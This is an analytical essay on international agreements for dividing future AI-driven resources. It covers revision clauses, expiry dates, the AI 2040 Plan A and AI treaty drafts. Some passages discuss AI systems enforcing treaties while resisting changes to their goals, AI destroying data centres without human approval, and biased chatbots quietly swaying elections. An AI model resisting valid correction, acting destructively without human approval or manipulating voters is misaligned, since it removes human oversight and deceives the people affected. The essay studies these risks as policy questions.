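Moorhouse distinguishes two kinds of regret. The first is regret about how a sensible decision turned out. A homeowner whose house never burns down gets nothing back for the premiums, but buying insurance was still sensible. Likewise, the state that would have won the race will have given up half of everything, but both sides knew when they signed that this would be true of one of them. The more serious worry is that a party later realises its reasoning was poor even given what it knew when it signed. This second kind of regret is why societies don't let children take on debts.

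For example, a government might think it has little use for a thousand times more resources and later discover many good uses for them. This would change its utility in the earlier example from logarithmic to linear. If it had accepted an equal split when it had a 90% chance of winning, it would now value the gamble it gave up at 9,000 units and regret settling for 5,000. If the odds had been even, the gamble would be worth only half a unit more than the split. An equal split at even odds would therefore cause little regret under this particular change of values, which is a good argument for settling before either side gets ahead.

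An early settlement holds up less well if reflection changes what people think resources are for, or who should have a share. Two governments that divided all resources between themselves might later decide that digital minds deserved most of them. Each government could still give away its own share, but neither could make the other do so.

Moorhouse also describes bets on moral questions, and later reflection would make these bets impossible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a moral view will prove correct on which each unit of resources does 100 times as much good. Ava cares whether the view is right and Ben doesn't, and each has 50 units. Ben promises Ava all his units if the view is right, in exchange for 6 of hers if it is wrong. The number of units Ben can expect to have rises from 50 to 50.4, while the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to 1,039.6.

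They can make the trade only before they learn the answer. Between two parties of equal wealth, it can at most double what Ava has if the view is right, however important she thinks that case is. In a large market she could multiply it by up to ten, because the view has a one in ten chance of being right. Moorhouse has individuals in mind, but states could make similar trades if they trusted somebody to judge the result. People who favour a long reflection might be uncomfortable with this, because the parties would be betting on its conclusions before it began.

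Moorhouse thinks the most promising early deals are sharing deals between great powers, which are also the hardest to arrange. He would introduce private deals gradually, with safeguards.

### The Russian vouchers

Moorhouse cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. He says most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and wealth became extremely concentrated among a small number of insiders.

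The prices were low. The vouchers had a face value of 10,000 rubles, worth about $32 when the programme began in October 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). They later traded for between 3,600 and 42,000 rubles. But The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* contradicts the claim that most people sold. In a poll of 1,201 people shortly before the vouchers expired in June 1994, 30% said they had sold theirs. Another 46% had invested them in companies or investment funds, 12% had given them away and 12% said they would do nothing. The poll doesn't show how the investments turned out, and many of the people who invested may have done badly too.

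The concentration of wealth also had other causes. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, studied a separate scheme of 1995 and 1996, in which the government gave selected investors stakes in 12 large companies as security for loans. He found that the scheme explains only a small part of the growth in wealth inequality, though many people blame it for the rise of the oligarchs. Only eight of the 87 Russians on Forbes' 2008 list of billionaires had any connection to it. He attributes the fortunes mainly to rising commodity prices, the restructuring of companies and the stock market boom that followed. The scheme's biggest winners were the Soviet-era managers who already ran the companies.

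So Moorhouse overstates how strongly the vouchers show that most people will sell a valuable claim for almost nothing. The vouchers do show that equal shares may not stay equal when some people understand the assets much better than others or have much more control over them. States have expert advisers, but a poor state in a financial crisis might still sell its share of the future cheaply, and the ruler who sold it might keep the money.

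### A jointly built superintelligence

In a forum thread on Moorhouse's summary, which he started under the name finm (2026), a commenter called OscarD proposed a different early deal. The United States and China would jointly build a "consensus" superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and aim it at "the good". OscarD worries that two powers that divided the universe between them could still fight, threaten each other or waste resources in a race to claim them.

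In the simpler version, the AI would give weight to each country's values, much as parties each have some influence in a parliament. In the more ambitious one, the countries would agree on some moral principles or a process of moral reflection, train the AI on both Western and Chinese texts, and let it act on its conclusions. OscarD expects each government to believe a fair process would vindicate its own system, so both might find the offer attractive. The AI could also enforce the agreement.

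The ambitious version suits confident states better than cautious ones. Suppose a state has logarithmic utility, thinks the AI has a 70% chance of reaching the state's view, and considers losing the argument as bad as losing the race. The joint AI is then worth 631 units to the state, far less than the 5,000 it would get from an equal split. It would have to be more than 92% sure of winning the argument to prefer the AI. If both states are that sure of opposite conclusions, at least one is badly mistaken, and it will find out only when it can no longer leave. Guaranteeing each side a say would reduce this risk, which favours the simpler version.

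Another commenter, Will Aldred, added that a joint AI would give humanity a united front if it ever met aliens. Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries could cooperate this closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe. Such a pause could also ease the conflict between waiting and insuring. If it kept either side from getting further ahead, the odds would stay roughly the same, and the states could negotiate the terms for longer without losing much of the surplus. But the pause would also need reliable enforcement, and a state that expected to win would have less reason to accept it.

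Owen Cotton-Barratt had some sympathy for early deals but doubted that anyone had explored more than a small part of the possibilities. He suggested that the parties agree now only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people to interpret them fairly later. That would reduce the harm from what the parties didn't know when they signed, but it would also give them weaker insurance against losing the race. The loser would rely on a promise of fair treatment, and the winner would have a strong incentive to argue that fairness required very little.

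## How an agreement could be made binding and still open to revision

General principles leave room to correct mistakes, but a strong party can exploit that flexibility, as it can with almost any clause that keeps a settlement open. In the worked example, B signs only because A can't reopen the division once A has grown. If new information were grounds for reopening it, A would have a strong incentive to find some.

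Suppose a permanent settlement has an equal chance of turning out good, worth 100, or poor, worth 20. On average it is worth 60. If the parties can revise the terms, they manage to improve half of the poor settlements to 80. Poor settlements are then worth 50 on average, and the deal as a whole is worth 75. But a revisable deal may also collapse, leaving the parties with nothing. If k is the added risk of collapse, revision is better when

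75(1 − k) > 60,

so k has to be below 20%.

A strong party could also use the revision clause to make good terms worse without ending the deal. Let x be the chance that it turns a good settlement into one worth 20. The revisable deal is then worth 75 − 40x if there is no risk of collapse, which is better than the permanent deal when x is below 37.5%. With a 10% risk of collapse, x must be below about 21%.

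These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones with much confidence. But they illustrate that a good revision clause has to fix many poor settlements without giving anyone a new way to wreck a good one. The main candidates differ a lot in how well they do this.

| Clause | What it could correct | How a party could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Terms that no longer have enough support for renewal | Build up strength before the date, then demand more |
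| Staged renegotiation | Mistakes about things nobody understood at signing | Delay the next stage until it is stronger |
| Review conference | Faults that all the parties recognise | Block the outcome to win something unrelated |
| Amendment by supermajority | Terms that only a few parties defend | Join a majority that takes from the minority |
| Right to leave | Terms that have become intolerable for one party | Leave once it is strong enough to gain by it |
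| Voiding by a later judge | Decisions that were foolish even when the parties made them | Call bad luck a mistake, or influence the judge |
| Cap on commitments | The size of the loss from any mistake | Use what it kept back to overpower the others |
| Narrow scope | Mistakes about everything the treaty leaves out | Move the competition to those subjects |

### Why an expiry date can restart a race

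An expiry date is the simplest protection against a permanent mistake, and everyone can tell when the date has arrived. It also changes how the parties behave before then.

In the earlier example of matched growth, patient states kept the deal because they would lose more later by breaking it than they would gain at once. Now suppose the deal ends on a fixed date. In the last year, breaking it earns 8 and keeping it earns 5, and there is no later cooperation to lose. Both sides know this, so neither expects the other to comply that year. Neither then has a reason to comply the year before, because the other won't reward it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so neither side has a reason to comply even in the first.

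Real governments probably don't reason that far ahead, and an AI enforcer could make breach impossible until the final day. But it would still have to deal with states lawfully preparing for the treaty's expiry. Suppose that when the treaty expires, two states will divide resources worth 1,000 in proportion to their strength, and that either can spend 60 beforehand to raise its share from 50% to 60%. If only one does so, it ends up with 540 instead of 500, and its rival gets 400. Both therefore do it, and they still split the resources equally, but each has wasted 60.

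Preparation would be a particular problem for a treaty that limits AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that developers who were confident the limits would lapse could spend the remaining time preparing for a burst of development. The parties might then have to restrict preparation too, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. Companies that wanted the limits to end would also know exactly when to lobby.

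The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. Any of them could end it from the last day of 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so in December 1934. Its navy had already begun designing battleships far above the treaty's size limit. Japan had other reasons to want a larger fleet, so the end date didn't cause the arms race, but everyone knew from it when the race could legally begin.

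One remedy is to make the treaty's end date uncertain. If the treaty had a 10% chance of ending each year and the states discounted the future at about 5%, next year's cooperation would count for roughly 0.85 as much as this year's, well above the 0.6 needed in the matched-growth example. But the treaty might then end at a very bad time, and a state that learned the date early would have a large advantage.

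*Staged renegotiation* means settling only part of the problem now. Moorhouse's paper for Forethought describes a first deal about resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest towards the end of that period. This helps if governments don't know how their values will change, or don't fully understand the AI advice they get. But if one side has become stronger by then, the new terms will reflect that, and much of the insurance will be gone. In the worked example, B would refuse a first stage that covered less than three-quarters of the value.

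### What happened to some temporary terms

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under interim agreements. Negotiations on definitive agreements started in 1969, and these came into force in 1973. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join a system that the United States dominated. The American member held a majority of the votes under the interim agreements, but the definitive agreements limited any member to 40%.

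MacAskill and Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a model for an international AI project, and MacAskill thinks any major new institution of this kind should have to seek reauthorisation after a set time. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, but a temporary treaty appeals to parties that expect their position to improve, as Intelsat's weaker members did, and B expects its position to get worse. The United States was willing to offer temporary terms because it needed foreign partners for a global network, and a better deal for France or Japan didn't threaten its security. The interim terms also stayed in force until the new ones were ready, so nobody could gain by letting them run out.

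The Antarctic Treaty, which 12 countries signed in 1959, has no expiry date. It allowed any of the countries active in Antarctica to call a review conference once the treaty had been in force for 30 years. If the conference adopted an amendment that failed to take effect within two years, any party could give notice to leave. Moorhouse says that the signatories included the review provision partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would turn out to be, and that the provision arguably made the treaty possible.

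No country called a review conference when the Antarctic Treaty's first 30 years ended in 1991, but the parties changed their minds about mining. In 1988 they agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under strict rules. Australia and France then refused to ratify the convention, and in 1991 the parties signed a protocol that banned mining instead. An enforcer that made the 1988 terms permanent at signing would have prevented this change, which nearly all the countries active in Antarctica soon accepted. From 2048, any of those countries can ask for a review of the protocol.

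The Antarctic Treaty's right to a review seems to have been safer than an expiry date would have been. If no country asked for a conference, the treaty continued, so no country had to build up its strength for a particular day. It also helped that Antarctica offered no military advantage worth a war. Much more would be at stake in a review of who may build advanced AI.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has argued that states limit a treaty's duration when they can't tell in advance who will gain most from it. One of her main examples is the original 25-year term of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawing from an AI treaty, and reports that this would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, so most of them required longer notice.

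Finke arrived at a four-month notice period by asking how quickly an outsider could catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a state outside the treaty began building one, members would want to be free to respond before it was finished. A longer notice period would better protect members from one another but leave them more exposed to outsiders.

Finke also looked at the terms for ending arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None of the treaties set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. The terms mostly covered states that wanted to leave before then.

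### Leaving without the weapons

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that artificial superintelligence would probably kill everyone if people built it with anything like current methods. The book's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out how states could prevent this. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration. The treaty would ban superintelligence, limit how much computation anyone may use to train AI, and put large groups of AI chips under international monitoring.

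The draft makes its details much easier to change than its purpose. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the monitoring agency could change the computing limits immediately, for 30 days. To keep a change in force longer, the agency would need a majority of those voting on a council of 15 states. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Every party would have to accept an amendment to the treaty's main text. Every three years, a conference would review how the treaty was working, but would have no separate power to change it.

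This is a sensible way to handle fast-changing technology, but limits can matter as much as purposes. Six council members could lower the computing limit so far that most useful AI research became illegal, or raise it so far that the ban achieved little. But if the same six thought somebody had found a safe way to build superintelligence, a single state could keep the ban in place. Requiring unanimity protects whoever likes the existing terms, as the European farm policy showed.

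Good amendments would pass more easily if they needed a supermajority instead of unanimity. Suppose there are ten parties, each with a 90% chance of supporting a good amendment and a 40% chance of supporting a bad one, independently of the others. If all ten have to agree, a good amendment passes only 35% of the time. If eight are enough, it passes 93% of the time, and a bad one passes about 1% of the time. But parties don't vote independently on a bad amendment that benefits them. Eight parties could vote to take everything from the other two and share it, and all eight would gain. The agreement would need to protect each party's basic share from such votes.

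Rival great powers may not accept even that. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would give other democracies much of a say in an agreement with the United States, because it would not want to risk being outvoted. The Soviet Union had the same objection to the Baruch Plan. If only two states sign, a majority vote requires both to agree.

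Under the draft, a state may leave with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause, but the draft also requires the departing state to spend those 12 months cooperating with the agency to make sure that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. The state would have to hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other members could still sabotage or bomb its facilities.

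*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a later version of the draft, says that one country's departure could lead others to race as well. Its notes say that the conditions for withdrawal go further than those the drafters readily found in past treaties.

This may not be a right to leave at all. A state that left would escape the meetings, the budget and some of the inspections, but it would still be bound by the ban, so leaving would not help if the ban itself turned out to be the mistake.

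Still, the condition addresses the original trade-off. A right to leave is dangerous to B because A keeps its strength when it leaves. If A had to give up whatever it could use to take B's share, A would have little to gain by leaving, and B could safely let it go. The same principle could apply to other clauses, since parties can safely reopen the terms if doing so doesn't change who would win a fight.

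A country leaving the agreement could not hand over its researchers' knowledge of how to build advanced AI, so it could start again if it found new chips. It would also have to surrender its existing chips before it could leave, so a government that no longer trusted the agency might prefer to cheat.

### Plan A and the old balance of power

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for slowing AI down. *AI 2040* presents its plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One of the six authors is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

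In Plan A, the United States and China agree to raise the permitted level of AI ability together. They can keep revising that level, and the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has worked out how to make superintelligence safe. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo talks about making progress reversible, by which he mainly means that if the deal breaks down, things should return roughly to how they were before it.

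This would not happen by itself, because both countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown. In Kokotajlo's example, a country is one year away from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029. If the deal fails in 2033, the country might be only a month away, so the slowdown would have made the eventual race faster.

Kokotajlo's solution is to give each side the ability to destroy the other's new data centres. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States could also build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that either could disable the other's without attacking its home territory. He wants the destruction to be so costly that nobody would threaten it over a tariff, but not so violent that it would start a world war.

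Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates how much faster an intelligence explosion could become under Plan A, as total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

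According to the essay, states probably would not carry out the destruction. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here discourage a state from punishing a breach. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

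Returning to the old balance of power would also favor the United States. Each country would keep some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. By 2040 China would have 20% of the world's active computing power and the United States 35%. If both lost everything except their stored chips, China would have 8% and the United States 80%. If China punished an American breach this way, it would therefore become much weaker than the United States.

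Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge and that a country might call the others' bluff. He thinks they would carry out the threat if they expected the alternative to be even worse, such as another country conquering the world. If they thought the danger was small, they might let the country go ahead, and they could be wrong about the danger. He still considers this much better than an uncontrolled race.

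Forethought's essay suggests programming AI systems to destroy the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

The essay leans towards limiting the number of chips from the start and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If that turned out to be a mistake, the countries could build more data centres, whereas reversing an early build-out would mean destroying very expensive property. When two policies look about equally promising, it makes sense to start with the one that is easier to abandon. The essay acknowledges that better software would leak to secret projects more easily than chips would, and that more computing power might make AI safer.

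*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the more basic problem that Plan A doesn't say how the countries would settle a disagreement before they started destroying each other's property. The post compares the plan to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and argues that there is little reason to think bargaining strength leads to wise decisions. Kokotajlo's own biggest worry is similar. He fears that regulators honestly trying to follow the plan will approve something dangerous. No revision clause will help once somebody has built a hostile superintelligence, so it may be wise to require more agreement to relax a limit than to tighten it.

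Plan A also ends with a change that might be permanent, and its reversible slowdown is meant to give people time to prepare for it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), around 2040 people would give the final say over things like nuclear weapons to AI systems they were very certain they could trust, while human governments kept making ordinary policy. The essay favours doing this within a decade or two, partly because agreements between rivals tend to fall apart.

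### Asking a wiser judge

Treaty drafters could also leave some decisions to someone who will know more. Contract law offers limited help with this, because courts can release a party that signed under duress, by mistake, or on outrageously unfair terms, but not one that showed poor judgment.

Moorhouse suggests wider grounds for voiding private deals. The parties could agree that their deal will be void if a future AI model decides it was poorly conceived given what they could have known at the time. He expects people and AI systems to become wiser during an intelligence explosion, so the later model might notice things the parties missed.

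The judge would have to distinguish a decision that was foolish when it was made from one that was reasonable but turned out badly. After two states have insured each other, the one that pulls ahead will regret signing and will be able to afford a long legal challenge. If the judge released it for that regret alone, the insurance would be worthless. The judge would need reliable records of what each side knew at signing. It would also have to be independent of the state that had pulled ahead, which would probably have the best AI.

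Voiding a bad deal can make things worse. In the example at the start of this section, a poor settlement is worth 20 and a collapse is worth nothing, so even a perfect judge would do harm by voiding a poor settlement, unless the parties replaced it with something better. A power to void is useful mainly when the terms are worse than having no deal. For a peace treaty, it would usually be better to let the judge suspend one term, or keep the old terms in force until the parties agreed on new ones.

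For an AI treaty, the judge might be a council of safety experts who decide when to relax the limits. Finke considers asking the council to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might dislike leaving such a question to experts, since some would worry more about unemployment and others would accept more risk. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems. That would be easier to check, but the list might omit the problem that turned out to matter. AI companies would also try to meet the conditions whether or not that made AI safe, while others might try to keep the limits after they were no longer useful.

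Finke recommends that the parties agree on limits for a fixed period and set up an organisation at the start. At the end of the period, the organisation would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. States could leave the agreement earlier in extraordinary circumstances. This puts off the hardest decision until people know more, but states would have to accept that decision before knowing what it was.

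### Committing less

Mistakes also do less damage if the parties commit less. Moorhouse suggests that nobody should be able to stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. He has individuals in mind, but a similar cap could work well for states.

In his example of the United States and China, a state with logarithmic utility values an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or 1 unit the same as a certain 100 units. Suppose each state promises the other a tenth of whatever it ends up with. The winner then has about 9,000 units and the loser about 1,000, so the gamble is worth about 3,000 to each. An equal split would be worth 5,000, so the states get more than half of the benefit while committing only a tenth of their resources. A state that later discovers a much better use for the resources it committed has lost relatively little.

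The cap protects the parties against their own mistakes better than against a breach by the other side. The winner would be nine times as rich as the loser and might refuse to pay. An equal split between states of equal strength would be easier to enforce.

A treaty can also cover fewer subjects. Moorhouse suggests that early deals could settle who owns future resources without settling what the owners may do with them. Owners who later changed their minds about what was worth doing could then act without anyone's permission. But they could use their resources to build weapons or cause great suffering, and Moorhouse separately considers restrictions to prevent this. Each restriction would protect somebody but would also lock in another judgment about what is harmful.

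States are good at finding whatever a narrow treaty has left out. After the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, the naval powers competed in building cruisers. A treaty that limited computing power would likewise encourage research into more efficient software. The parties might then want to broaden the treaty, so even a narrow agreement would need some way to change.

### Whose consent counts

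An enforcer also has to recognize when the parties have validly changed the terms. One built to resist every attempt to alter its goals might treat a valid revision as an attack. Its designers would have to make accepting valid revisions one of its original goals and specify who could propose them.

The simplest method is to give each head of government a key and require both keys to revise the treaty. Anyone who seized power in B would then hold B's key, so A could revise the treaty by helping a friendly general stage a coup. It might also be unclear who B's government was. For more than twenty years after 1949, governments in Beijing and Taipei both claimed to represent China. An enforcer that had to choose between two such governments would be making a highly political decision.

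Requiring legislatures, courts or voters to approve revisions as well would make a seizure of power less useful and make it harder for two rulers to revise a treaty at their people's expense. But each additional approval gives somebody else a veto. If four bodies each had an independent 80% chance of approving a good revision, it would pass only 41% of the time.

Even a legitimate government may agree to a treaty because it was threatened or deceived. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. A state can also challenge its own consent if it was defrauded or its negotiator was bribed. These rules are hard to apply to bargains between rivals, who often negotiate because of the threat of war. In the worked example, A promises B a larger share only because B would otherwise attack, so an enforcer that rejected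 everything agreed under threat would have to reject the treaty it was meant to enforce.

Coercion should be easier to recognise once the enforcer is working. If B refuses a revision, it keeps its current share, which the enforcer protects. So if B suddenly agrees to accept 30 instead of 50 for nothing in return, there is a good chance that A has threatened it in a way the enforcer doesn't cover. A might have threatened to cut off B's food imports, for example, or to harm its president's family. But B might also have decided that the resources should go to someone who needs them more, which is the kind of moral correction that a revisable treaty should allow.

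Suppose 5% of proposed revisions are coerced. The enforcer detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. About two-thirds of the revisions it flags will be honest. Rejecting every flagged revision would block many good changes, so the enforcer might do better to delay them and ask again after an election, or once the suspected threat had passed. However, the delay could make an urgent correction come too late.

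Manipulation is harder to detect, because people who have been manipulated sincerely agree. Kokotajlo warned on the 80,000 Hours podcast that slightly biased chatbots could swing elections without anyone noticing. If A's companies supplied most of the AI advisers in B, voters and officials there might come to believe that the treaty was unfair to A, and their votes could still pass any ordinary test of a free vote.

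The enforcer could check whether people in B still supported the change after consulting advisers that A had no part in building, or after hearing the best case against it. This would help against a single source of influence, though less if all the advisers shared a bias. Someone would also have to decide what separates persuasion from manipulation, since good arguments change people's minds too. An enforcer that treated every change of mind as manipulation would make the original terms permanent.

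The parties could limit the harm from a mistaken revision by making revisions provisional. If B agreed to give up part of its share, A could use those resources for ten years but not consume or sell them. They would then return to B unless B confirmed the change. This works for land or computing power, but not for a decision to dismantle the enforcer, because a stronger A would have no reason to let anyone rebuild it.
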